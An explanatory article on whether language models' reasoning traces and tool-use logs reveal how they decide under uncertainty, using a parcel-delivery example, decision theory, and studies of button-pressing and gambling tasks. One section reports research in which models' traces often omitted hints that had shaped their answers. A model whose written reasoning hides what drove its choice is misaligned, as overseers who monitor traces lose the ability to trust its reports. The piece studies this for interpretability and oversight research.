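# Whether reasoning traces and tool-use logs reveal how language models reach decisions under uncertainty

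## What an AI agent's records contain and what they could reveal

A language model is a neural network that takes in a passage of text and produces the words that come next. An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act, for instance by searching the web, running code or querying a database. The facilities it uses to act are called tools, and each use of one is a tool call.

An agent leaves two records of a decision. The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text the model writes before its answer or next action. The tool-use log lists every tool call in order, with its inputs and result. Developers read both when something goes wrong, and safety researchers search traces for signs of deception that do not appear in the final answer. Both groups assume that the records contain information about how the model reached its choice. This assumption is hardest to check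 for decisions under uncertainty, where nobody yet knows all the facts that determine the best option. A forecast, unlike a long division, does not have steps that anyone can verify. The model could have weighed the evidence in many ways, and the weighing described in the trace may not match the one that produced the answer.

### A parcel due on Friday

Suppose someone asks a model on a Wednesday evening whether a parcel will reach Leeds by Friday. The prompt contains the question, a tracking number, a passing remark that the neighbour thinks this carrier is always late, and descriptions of two tools. One tool returns the carrier's latest status for the parcel, and the other returns a weather forecast.

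The model processes the prompt and writes that the carrier's status matters most, so it will look that up first. It then writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format giving the tool's name and the tracking number. The model cannot run anything itself, so the surrounding program detects the call, queries the carrier and adds to the conversation that the parcel left Glasgow at six that evening. The model runs again on the longer text. It writes that the trip usually takes a day but that snow could close the road, then calls the forecast tool, which returns a 60% chance of heavy snow on Thursday. On its third pass, it writes that a day's delay would still leave Friday for delivery, and it answers "yes, probably".

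This cycle of reasoning, call, result and further reasoning is the agent loop. *Thinking Mode*, a programmers' guide from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, shows a real example. Asked about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, the model wrote that it needed the date first, called a date tool, worked out that tomorrow was 20 April, called a weather tool and answered. The program ends the loop at the first response without a tool call. When the user then asked about Guangzhou, the model called the weather tool without looking up the date again, because it already had it. A log of only the second question would omit the date lookup that the answer depended on.

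The weather tool in DeepSeek's example is a dummy that returns "Cloudy 7~13°C" for any city. The model wrote in its trace that the two cities had the same weather, and it reported the figure. So a log can accurately record what a tool returned without showing what the weather actually was.

An observer of the parcel decision can see only some of these stages. How much they can see depends on whether they run the model on their own machines or send requests to a company's servers through its programming interface (API). Running the model themselves requires a developer to have published the network's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour.

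| Stage | In the parcel example | Model on the researcher's machines | Typical commercial API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Question, neighbour's remark, tool descriptions | Yes | Yes |
| Internal computation | Numbers inside the network | Yes | No |
| Written reasoning | "Look up the carrier first" | Yes | A summary, or nothing |
| Tool call | Carrier status, tracking number | Yes | Yes |
| Tool result | Left Glasgow at six | Yes | Usually |
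| Next step | Snow could close the road; call the forecast | Yes | The call, with at most a summary of the reasoning |
| Answer | "Yes, probably" | Yes | Yes |

### Tokens, activations and probes

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "the parcel should arrive by", it might give "Friday" 70%, "Thursday" 12%, and spread the rest over thousands of others. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model generates its reasoning, tool calls and answers this way.

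Written reasoning can affect a model's answer because every new token becomes input for the later ones. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC AGI 3 scores* gives an example from a benchmark of interactive puzzles. The test program had been discarding the private reasoning of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol after each move and also cutting off the oldest moves. OpenAI holds that together these faults helped explain why the model struggled to learn as it played. Because there were two faults, the tripled score does not show how much the lost reasoning alone mattered. But a model does not have to use its written reasoning. When the model in the parcel example produces the word "yes", its input includes the prompt and the tool results as well as the trace, and it can draw on them directly.

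Because a model's output is partly random, the same prompt can yield different traces and answers, and one run is only a sample of what the model does. Programmers can often reduce the randomness with the temperature setting, but DeepSeek's thinking mode ignores it, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove it whenever reasoning is on. Researchers using these services have to repeat each question many times and compare proportions.

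To produce each token, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers from the layer below. A network with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer produces 655,360 activations for every token, but only the token appears in the output. If the model has in some sense settled on "yes" before it writes any reasoning, the activations are the place to look for evidence of it.

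Nobody can read them by eye. A probe is a small classifier that learns to extract one piece of information from them, and the commonest kind, the linear probe, does very little arithmetic. It multiplies each activation $a_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_na_n + b)}}$$

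In a toy example, a network has three activations, 0.8, −1.2 and 0.5. A probe multiplies them by its weights, 1.5, −0.5 and 2.0, to get 1.2, 0.6 and 1.0, then adds these products and a constant of −1.0 to get 1.8. The logistic function converts 1.8 to about 0.86, so the probe gives about an 86% chance that the model will answer "yes".

The probe's weights are learned from examples. A researcher runs the model on a few thousand parcel questions, saves the activations at a fixed point, such as just before the first word of reasoning, and labels each set with the model's eventual answer. A fitting procedure finds the weights that bring the probe's probabilities closest to those labels, and the researcher then tests the probe on questions not used in the fitting. The probe is deliberately a simple weighted sum, so that it can mostly only pick up what the network has already represented in an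 accessible form. A large classifier might work out the answer from the question by itself.

Even so, a successful probe may not have found a decision in the activations. If the answer to most questions that mention snow is "no", a probe could score well just by detecting snow. A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. To show that the network uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes too.

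### Three meanings of "reveal"

A claim that a trace reveals how a model decided can mean that the record predicts the choice, that the written steps cause it, or that the record includes every factor that influenced it. People conflate these meanings, and the parcel example shows how much they differ.

In the first hypothetical case, the neighbour's remark alone determines the model's answer. Once the network has processed the remark, the answer will be "no", and the model then writes a gloomy paragraph about snow. Anyone who reads the paragraph can predict the answer, but the paragraph doesn't cause it, because the answer is still "no" if a researcher deletes the paragraph. The paragraph also doesn't fully disclose the basis for the answer, because it never mentions the remark.

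The trace could instead go back and forth between the snow and the spare day and end without favouring either answer. The model might then answer "no" in 80 of 100 runs when a researcher makes it answer at once, but in 50 of 100 when it writes the trace first. Writing the trace changes how often the model answers "no", yet someone reading the trace could predict the answer no better than by tossing a coin. The trace also doesn't account for the choice, because it again omits the neighbour's remark, which still changes some of the answers to "no".

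Finally, suppose the trace only lists three things to consider, namely the carrier's status, the forecast and the neighbour's remark. The list is complete, because those are exactly the factors that affect the answer. But it can't be used to predict the answer, because it is the same before every "yes" and every "no". Deleting it doesn't change the answer either, because the network gets the three items directly from the prompt and the tool results.

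Each meaning needs its own experiment. To test prediction, a researcher removes the answers from the traces, including any closing line that states the conclusion, then shows the traces to an observer and counts correct guesses. To test causation, the researcher edits or deletes part of the trace, lets the model continue from there, and compares the answers. To test disclosure, researchers usually use ablation: they remove one piece of evidence at a time to find out what changes the answer, then check whether the trace mentions it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a similar test by adding hints to quiz questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's trace mentioned it 39% of the time.

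An experiment can refute a claim of disclosure but can never fully establish one. Claims of prediction and causation don't have this limitation. The difficulty is that researchers can only remove the factors that someone thought of, and no one would think to check whether the typeface of the tracking number changed the answer. Much of the literature calls a trace faithful when it correctly reports what produced the answer, so it helps to check which of these experiments a paper uses to support that description.

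The same distinctions apply to tool-use logs. If a model is more likely to answer "no" after looking up the forecast, the lookup helps predict its answer. Swapping the forecast for a sunny one and getting a different answer shows that the forecast had an effect. The log itself records what the model fetched, but not how much of it the model used.

### What the providers show

Most large commercial providers do not let outsiders read the trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, its guide for developers as of November 2026, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newer Claude models they have to request it. Anthropic sends the full reasoning as an encrypted string, which the developer returns with the next request. Anthropic says it withholds the full reasoning to prevent misuse. It adds that on several recent models,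 requests to reveal the reasoning in the ordinary answer may be refused.

Other companies also limit what users can see of a model's reasoning. According to OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, the company reports how many reasoning tokens its GPT models used but not the tokens themselves. An earlier edition describes summaries that developers must opt in to. Google provides only "thought summaries" for its Gemini 2.5 and 3 models but charges for the full thoughts. SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* describes summaries and encrypted text for Grok 4.7.

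DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss models are exceptions. DeepSeek's API returns the chain of thought as plain text next to the answer, and anyone can download the gpt-oss weights. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to process the raw traces and notes that the company's hosted models will not offer the same "for the time being". Access to Claude's reasoning has narrowed. According to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking output and the Claude 4 models switched to summaries. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an outsider could have repeated the hint experiment on the same full text that Anthropic studied, which is no longer possible with a current Claude model.

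When something is missing from a summary of a reasoning trace, a researcher cannot tell which model left it out. Suppose the summary of the parcel decision doesn't mention the neighbour. The model may never have written about him, or the summarising model may have dropped the sentence as a minor point. Any count of omissions therefore mixes the behaviour of two models. Anthropic's assurance that summaries keep the "key ideas" does not settle the question, because a good summariser would cut a stray remark that ought not to matter. Summaries also drop intermediate reasoning steps, so Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, analysed only the 14 models with complete traces, out of 27 in their four-in-a-row tournament.

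Having only a summary limits tests of causation more. On an open model, a researcher can delete the sentence about snow, let the model continue and see whether "yes" becomes "no". Editing a Claude summary can't change the answer, because the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary. The researcher also can't cut the trace off a third of the way through and ask for an answer to find out how early the model had settled on one.

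Changing what came before the reasoning is also getting harder. For some developer accounts, Anthropic now returns an error if the developer changes the instructions, tools or messages that precede an earlier block of reasoning. The developer can avoid the error by dropping the block, but then the model no longer sees it. So a researcher with such an account cannot remove the neighbour's remark from the prompt while keeping the existing reasoning.

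Reasoning cannot be turned off in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Grok 4.7, so even the simplest comparison, between reasoning on and reasoning off, is impossible for these leading models. OpenAI also withholds token probabilities while reasoning is on, so outsiders have to use repeated runs to estimate how close a model came to answering "no".

Outsiders still control the inputs. They can start again with a sunny forecast, or without the neighbour, and count how often the answer changes. This shows which evidence affects the choice, but not what the model wrote about that evidence. Outsiders also still have most of the tool-use log, because the developer's own program usually carries out the calls. However, SpaceXSI encrypts the outputs of tools that run on its own servers. GPT-6 models can also go on reasoning and calling other tools while a slow one is still running, so a call's place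 in the log does not by itself show which earlier results had arrived when the model made the call.

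## Why the same choices can come from different decision processes

Two agents can make identical choices while having different beliefs and preferences. Economists call two explanations of the same choices observationally equivalent when no observation of those choices favours either. An outsider with an ordinary API account could therefore ask the parcel question thousands of times, varying the forecast and carrier status, until they could predict the model's answer every time, and still not know how the model decides.

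### One price, two explanations

An agent holds a bet that pays £10 if a parcel arrives by Friday and nothing otherwise. The agent would swap the bet for £4 in cash but no less, so it values the bet at £4.

The standard theory of decisions under uncertainty, subjective expected utility, explains a price like this with two ingredients. One is the agent's belief $p$, its probability that the parcel arrives. The other is its utility, which measures how much it values each sum of money. If $x$ pounds have a utility of $x^a$, the price of £4 means that

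$$p \times 10^a = 4^a, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 0.4^a$$

With $a = 1$, utility is the same as money and the belief is 0.4. With $a = 0.5$, utility is the square root of money, so each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, and the belief is 0.632. The price is therefore equally consistent with an agent that doubts the parcel will arrive and doesn't mind risk, and with one that expects the parcel but dislikes risk.

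Raising the stakes doesn't help a researcher tell the two agents apart. If the bet pays $S$ pounds, each agent's price is $p^{1/a} \times S$, and $p^{1/a}$ is 0.4 for both. Both agents would pay £40 for a bet that pays £100 and £400,000 for one that pays £1 million, so collecting more of these prices wouldn't help either.

A bet on a fair coin separates them at once, because the researcher already knows the probability and only the utility can vary.

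| Bet | Belief 0.4, $a = 1$ | Belief 0.632, $a = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| £10 if the parcel arrives | £4 | £4 |
| £100 if the parcel arrives | £40 | £40 |
| £10 if a fair coin lands heads | £5 | £2.50 |
| £10 if the parcel does not arrive | £6 | £1.35 |

The bet against the parcel also works, but only if the agent's probabilities for "arrives" and "does not arrive" add up to 1. The coin bet works only if the agent accepts that the coin is fair and values money the same way in both bets. A researcher would have to check these conditions for a language model.

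A model may diagnose heart disease in a doubtful case because it thinks the disease is likely, or because it treats a missed case as much worse than a false alarm. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this ambiguity by asking each model separately for the probability of disease, then working out what relative weights on the two errors would make its decisions sensible given that probability. The method depends on the model acting on the probability it states. When the researchers added random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, the typical ratios between the weights changed by at most 2.5%. This suggests that the method tolerates random noise, but it offers less reassurance about a model whose stated probabilities consistently differ from the ones it acts on.

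### The scale of values and the amount of noise

Real agents don't always choose the option they value most, so researchers usually describe their choices with a softmax rule. If option $i$ has value $V_i$, the agent picks it with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{V_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ describes how random the choices are. It is part of the researcher's description of the agent, not the temperature setting in an API call. The values are usually weighted sums, in which the carrier's status might have more weight than the forecast.

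If "yes" has a value of 2, "no" has a value of 1, and the temperature $T$ is 1, the agent answers "yes" 73% of the time. If all the weights double, the values become 4 and 2. But if the temperature also doubles, dividing each value by it gives 2 and 1 again, so the agent still answers "yes" 73% of the time. An agent with strong preferences that it follows erratically therefore makes the same choices, in the same proportions, as one with mild preferences that it follows more closely.

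Researchers handle this by fixing one of the quantities. Yamin and colleagues set the noise at 1 and reported only ratios, such as the cost of a missed disease relative to a false alarm. Chen and colleagues left the temperature out of their models of four-in-a-row play, because scaling the weights has the same effect. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, gave the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, then measured how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility on that scale. These conventions are reasonable, but they limit what the numbers mean. Helzner's measure supports comparisons only within one experimental design, since the best outcome in another design might be worth far more.

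Most of this work assumes the softmax rule. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out an exception: when a model must answer with a single token, the rule that selects the token is exactly a softmax, so a researcher can treat the network's raw scores for the options as values. The paper leaves open whether preferences measured this way persist when the model reasons at length first.

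### Goals and planning errors

The scale problem is fairly harmless, since doubling every value doesn't change which option the agent prefers. A worse problem arises if the agent may be bad at getting what it wants. A log in which an agent checks the carrier's status ten times before answering could come from an agent that wants to be certain and has good reason to check, or from one that wants to answer quickly but plans badly.

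*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed how general this problem is. It splits an agent into a reward function $R$, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into the agent's complete behaviour, or policy, $\pi$. So $p(R) = \pi$, and an observer who knows $\pi$ wants to work out $p$ and $R$.

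Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy $\pi$. The one-line proof pairs the reward function with a planner that ignores it and always outputs $\pi$. An agent that answers every parcel question perfectly could therefore have any reward function, given the right planning errors.

The natural reply is that such an explanation is absurdly contrived and that a sensible observer would prefer a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that this doesn't work. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they consider these explanations of the same policy:

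- The agent has no goals, and its planner just carries out the policy.
- The agent gets a point whenever it does what the policy prescribes, and it always takes the action with the most points.
- The agent loses a point whenever it does what the policy prescribes, and it always takes the action with the fewest points.

None of these explanations helps identify what the agent wants, yet each is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation of the agent's behaviour. Running that shortest explanation produces the agent's policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any explanation on the list.

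The same reasoning applies to an explanation that people would accept, such as that the agent wants accurate answers and plans well. Negating both parts gives an agent that wants inaccurate answers but plans so badly that it always does the opposite of what it wants. Its behaviour is identical, and the program is barely longer. An assistant trying to help this agent would need to know which explanation was true, because the two call for opposite help.

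Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer has complete knowledge of the policy and the environment, so watching the agent for longer can't help. They also assume a "reasonable" programming language, one that can express simple operations, such as negation or picking the largest number, in a short program. Without this assumption, someone could design a language that expresses their preferred explanation in one character, but there is no agreed definition of which languages are reasonable. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but the construction doesn't depend on the agent being human. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) extends the conclusion to beliefs: knowing an agent's policy isn't enough to separate its beliefs, preferences and biases.

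To show that a preference for simplicity misleads observers, Armstrong and Mindermann need the explanation that people would accept to be clearly longer than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is, but do not prove it. They argue that a realistic account of a person must specify the size of every bias, that people disagree about what counts as a bias, and that nobody has found a simple method despite centuries of trying.

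These grounds are weaker than they look. If the behaviour is complicated, the shortest explanation that generates it can be very complicated too. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer than the true one, since they have to contain it. The argument also seems to prove too much. For any history of the universe, someone could write a degenerate physics in which the universe starts empty and the only law is that this exact history then happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The version with two minus signs is harder to dismiss, because it is at most a couple of symbols longer than the original, and such a small difference is a weak basis for deciding what an agent wants.

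Armstrong still thinks it is sometimes possible to know what someone wants. An observer needs some assumptions that don't come from watching behaviour, and people evidently share enough of them to understand one another. He hopes that a few labelled examples of biases and preferences might be enough for an algorithm to start learning from psychology papers and fiction. He also describes a pessimistic case, in which some biases resemble preferences so closely that the labels don't generalise. For a language model, someone would have to label the ten status checks as a preference or a mistake before anyone could use the log to learn more about the model's goals.

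### When a predictive model is enough

Many economists would question whether the hidden process matters. Paul Samuelson, in *Consumption Theory in Terms of Revealed Preference* (1948), reconstructed a consumer's preferences from what they buy at different prices, without asking how they think. Milton Friedman, in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions. In his best-known example, an observer can predict an expert billiards player's shots by treating him as if he solved equations for the angles, even though he doesn't.

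By this standard, the ambiguity in the parcel bet is acceptable, because a bookmaker who sells only bets on the parcel arriving can treat both agents the same way.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, apply a similar standard to AI. They find that highly capable models are "usefully described as holding beliefs", and that inferred beliefs generally predict outputs better in more capable models. The usefulness of this description does not establish what happens inside the network. The description also does not require perfect rationality. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether the probabilities a model states fit its actions without assuming that it strictly maximises utility, but it does assume that the model's values depend only on the action and the true state of the world. Without some such limit, a researcher could explain away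 any mismatch by saying the evidence had changed the model's values.

An "as if" description can also match a model's decisions better than the model's own account does. Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout four kinds of clinical problem. For each patient, the model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The costs that the researchers inferred from a model's decisions matched 61% to 82% of those decisions, depending on the model, while the costs that the models reported matched only 24% to 60%. The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to the same decisions. The models also deferred almost every time in some settings, which makes their behaviour easy to match. Even so, a model's past decisions would predict its next one better than its reported costs would.

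The two agents can make different choices when conditions change. Suppose the carrier announces that the parcel has a 50% chance of arriving by Friday, and both agents believe it. The agent with a belief of 0.4 raises its price from £4 to £5, while the agent with a belief of 0.632 cuts its price from £4 to £2.50. The bookmaker could not have predicted from its records that the same news would move their prices in opposite directions.

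Yamin and colleagues tested real models with a similar change. In some runs they told the model how bad each kind of error was, and in others they gave it an accurate probability of disease for the patient. They predicted how much each prompt would improve the decisions if it changed only its target, either how the model weighed errors or what it believed about the patient. For the prompts about errors, the predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56, so the description predicted the effect fairly well. For the probability prompts the correlation was −0.26, so decisions tended, if anything, to improve less where the predicted improvement was larger.

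The probability prompts apparently changed more than the models' beliefs. When a prompt contained an explicit probability, the models acted as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis. Allowing for this change raised the correlation to 0.75, but the researchers could estimate the change only from decisions made after the prompt. A developer deciding beforehand whether to supply better probabilities would not have had that estimate.

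### Data that can separate rival explanations

Bets with known probabilities are the textbook way to separate beliefs from utilities, and the coin example shows why. In practice they may help very little. Helzner proved that choices among lotteries with stated probabilities can determine an agent's utilities if the lotteries are varied enough. He then simulated agents choosing among such lotteries and compared the results with those from an equal number of extra choices under uncertainty. The lotteries narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1%. In the parcel example the agent names an exact price, whereas a noisy choice shows only which option the agent happened to pick. A standard check of the statistical method passed even though the data could barely distinguish beliefs from utilities.

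Changing the inputs can distinguish processes that usually lead to the same action. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and models press four buttons to find the one that most often showed red. A player who keeps pressing button B may be following the evidence or just repeating itself, so the researchers hid some of the buttons in some rounds. With B hidden, a player following the evidence should move to the remaining button most likely to be the right one, while a player just repeating itself has no reason to prefer that button. The researchers also estimated quantities such as memory and bias for each player, but these estimates are informative only if the same fitting method can recover known values from simulated players.

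Reasoning traces can record moves that a model considered but didn't choose. In studies of people playing four-in-a-row, researchers have to infer which moves a player considered. Chen and colleagues could take them from the models' reasoning traces, using GPT-5 to turn each trace into a tree of possible moves and replies. They then compared two accounts of how a model uses its tree. In the full-tree account, the model works back from the furthest positions it wrote about. In the next-move account, it judges only the position right after its own next move. The accounts often predict the same move, but on the turns where they disagreed, only the next-move account was right 1,236 times and only the full-tree account was right 512 times. Chen and colleagues couldn't have made this comparison from the final moves alone, because both accounts start from the moves in the trace. But the trees contain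 only what the models wrote, and a model could evaluate positions without writing about them.

Measurements inside the network can detect some of that unwritten computation. Guiomar and colleagues used their fitted description of behaviour to predict how a player's internal evidence should build up from round to round, then found activations in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b that tracked the predicted pattern. Two processes that produce the same choices may predict different activations, so these measurements can provide evidence against one of them. The match is still a correlation, with the same limit as a successful probe.

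## What a model's choice of evidence shows about its beliefs

An agent that can look things up before it decides has to choose what to check. If it thinks snow is the main threat to the parcel, it has a reason to call the forecast tool first, so its searches may show something about its beliefs that its final answer doesn't. Psychologists have recorded people's searches since the 1970s to compare theories of choice. Researchers can do the same with language models, provided the task is simple enough to calculate how each piece of evidence should change the model's beliefs.

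### What people look at before choosing a bet

Mouselab, a computerised method from 1988, tracks how people search for information before making a choice. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder, 2021) describes how it works. A participant sees a table of covered cells. The top row hides the probability of each outcome, and every other row hides what one bet would pay under each outcome. The participant clicks cells to uncover them and eventually picks a bet. Researchers can see from the clicks what the participant looked at and in what order.

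Mouselab data became evidence in a dispute over the priority heuristic, a rule for choosing between bets. Three psychologists proposed it in 2006 and supported it by showing how well it predicted people's choices. Suppose one bet pays £50 with a probability of 60% and £10 otherwise, while another pays £80 with a probability of 30% and £5 otherwise. Someone following the rule compares the worst payoffs first, and decides on that basis if they differ by at least a tenth of the largest payoff on offer. Here they differ by only £5, less than the required £8, so the person compares the chances of getting the worst payoff, which are 40% and 70%. These differ by 30 percentage points, and a gap of ten is enough to decide, so the person takes the £50 bet. If the chances had also been close, the person would have taken the £80 bet for its larger top prize.

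Someone who multiplies every payoff by its probability also takes the £50 bet, because it is worth £34 on average, while the £80 bet is worth £27.50. The choice therefore favours neither account. *One-reason decision making in risky choice* identifies this as a serious problem with studies of the heuristic, because the bet the heuristic predicts is often the one that the other information favours too.

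The two people should click differently, however, because a follower of the heuristic compares one bet's worst payoff with the other's, while someone calculating averages goes back and forth between each payoff and its probability. Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008), in *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, tested the heuristic against records of this kind. The heuristic explained some of the variation in how much attention people gave to payoffs, but not how often they moved between payoffs and probabilities.

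In *Postscript*, the heuristic's inventors, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, replied that only 3 of the 28 tests went significantly against the heuristic. They agreed that the test of payoff–probability moves was more important than the others but disputed its interpretation. They argued that people have to read the table before comparing anything in it, and that reading it involves many payoff–probability moves whatever rule they use afterwards.

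In the published predictions for bets with two outcomes, moves between a payoff and its probability make up 57% of all moves in the choosing phase for someone calculating expected utility, and no more than a third for someone using the heuristic. When the reading phase is included, the first figure stays at 57% and the second rises to between 42% and 50%. Mouselab doesn't record when reading ends and choosing begins, so the test has to use the combined figures, which are much harder to tell apart.

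Brandstätter and colleagues also objected to a summary ratio that divides payoff–probability moves by moves between like items. They predicted a ratio of 4 for people who evaluate one bet at a time and 0.5 for people who compare like with like, so a group split evenly between the two would average 2.25, not 1. That is right if researchers average each person's ratio. If they add up everyone's moves first, the even split gives 6 moves to 5, or 1.2, and a result of 1.8 would be above the even split instead of below it. A group average can also hide a mixture of strategies. *(Re)Visiting the Decision Factory*, a later chapter on Mouselab, lists the study of individual differences among the main advantages of process data.

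The reply mentions another pattern relevant to language models. In a 1983 study by Russo and Dosher, roughly half of people's eye movements fitted like-with-like comparison, but over two thirds of their verbal reports did, so the two measures gave different impressions of the same decisions.

Even a complete record of clicks isn't enough to identify a strategy. In a later version of Mouselab, people pay a small fee to uncover rewards along branching paths and then choose a path. Skirzyński and colleagues report that an earlier team found 79 strategies by going through the participants' clicks by hand. Their own automatic method described four, which covered about half of the relevant cases.

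### The four-button task

Mouselab shows what people attend to, but its covered cells contain plain facts, so uncovering them reveals little about how people weigh unreliable evidence. Guiomar and colleagues used a button game in which every result is unreliable evidence. One of four buttons, A to D, shows red with a probability of 0.9 and green otherwise. The other three show red half the time. The player presses a button in each of 2 to 15 rounds, then names the one that favours red. A correct answer earns 100 points and a wrong one loses 100. The presses themselves earn nothing, so the only reason to choose one button over another is the information it provides.

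Suppose a player presses A twice and sees red both times, then presses B and sees green. All the buttons were equally likely at the start, so the posterior probability of each hypothesis (its probability given these results) is proportional to how likely the results would be if that hypothesis were true.

| Button favouring red | Probability of these results | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405 | 0.60 |
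| B | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.18 |

The best next press is A, although a player might expect to learn more from a button they haven't tried. Guiomar and colleagues worked backwards from the last round through all 490,314 possible tallies of reds and greens, and found that pressing the available button with the highest posterior is optimal for this game at every game length. With a weaker bias or fewer hidden buttons, this rule sometimes fell slightly short of the best possible score.

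In each round, every button has a 50% chance of being unavailable. If A is unavailable after the three presses above, a player guided by the evidence picks C or D, while a player who repeats the last action picks B. Making A unavailable also helps identify a model that favors letters near the start of the alphabet. Such a model would press A when it could, as a good reasoner would, but would press B when A was unavailable.

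A single press still proves very little. A player pressing at random would choose C or D two-thirds of the time, and a press of B could reflect either repetition or a preference for early letters. The method depends on thousands of rounds in which these explanations predict different buttons.

### Gathering evidence and using it

A wrong final answer can come from pressing uninformative buttons or from misreading what they showed. To separate these causes, Guiomar and colleagues took each player's actual presses and calculated how often someone applying Bayes' rule to the same results would have named the right button. The optimal player's success rate minus this figure is the sampling loss, the drop in success due to gathering poor evidence. This figure minus the player's actual success rate is the inference loss, the drop due to using the evidence badly.

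The optimal player succeeds 68% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and its success rate rises from 42% with two presses to 83% with fifteen. The human results come from 46 people who each played 100 games in a one-hour competition. The researchers tested models in 36 conditions, with at least 1,400 games in each. Eight of the models played at both low and high reasoning effort. The newest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were from 2025.

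| Player | Sampling loss (points) | Inference loss (points) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal player | 0 | 0 | 68% |
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 61% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 7.9 | 11.4 | 49% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 4.1 | 1.2 | 63% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 7.3 | 15.6 | 45% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 6.4 | 1.9 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low effort | 7.4 | 22.8 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high effort | 4.6 | 2.2 | 61% |

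People and the better models reached similar scores in different ways. People chose nearly the best buttons to press but made mistakes in using the results, while models at high effort used their evidence almost perfectly but gathered worse evidence. Every model had a higher sampling loss than people, and the difference was statistically significant in all conditions except Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort.

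On average across the eight models, extended reasoning cut the inference loss by 10.9 points but the sampling loss by only 3.0. Grok 3 mini was one exception. Its inference loss was already only 1.7 points at low effort, and it was 2.0 with more reasoning.

Guiomar and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly improves inference. Most of the improvement in scores did come from inference, but the scores don't show that reasoning hardly changed how the models chose evidence. Low-effort models had more inference loss than sampling loss to begin with, about 14 points compared with 8. Bad sampling also lowers scores less in this game, because even haphazard presses produce useful results if the model interprets them well. The worst sampling loss of any model was 12.6 points, whereas the worst inference loss was about 35.

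At low effort, the buttons GPT-5 pressed had a posterior probability of around 25%, as if it were ignoring the evidence. At high effort, that figure rose to 61% by the end of the longest games. Its presses now depended heavily on what it had seen, yet its sampling loss fell by less than a point. Averaged over the eight models, extended reasoning raised the posterior of the buttons they pressed by 18 points, nearly as much as the 21-point rise for their final choices.

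A more direct measure of whether searches reflect beliefs is the posterior probability of the pressed button divided by the highest posterior among the available buttons. In the earlier example, with A hidden, pressing C scores 1 and pressing B scores 0.2. The eight models averaged 0.67 at low effort and 0.75 at high effort. People followed the evidence more closely than the high-effort models did, and the difference was largest when the most probable button was hidden.

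This score also makes the comparison fairer because it leaves out invalid presses. The human interface didn't let people press a hidden button, but a model could name one in its text and waste the round, so some of the models' sampling loss may be a failure to follow instructions. People still did better than the models on this score.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably mean better choices either. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens before each press and 2,000 to 5,000 before its final answer. But the final answers improved most across the models.

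### Two traces from one game

Guiomar and colleagues reproduce gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about the same 15-round history at low and high effort. In that history, the right answer, A, had shown three reds and one green.

| Button | Reds | Greens | Share of reds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 75% | 0.44 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.14 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 71% | 0.29 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.14 |

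At low effort, the model wrote that C had come up twice, both times red, and answered C. That describes the first two rounds but omits the five later presses of C, two of which were green. At high effort, it listed all fifteen rounds, calculated the share of reds for each button, recounted, and answered A.

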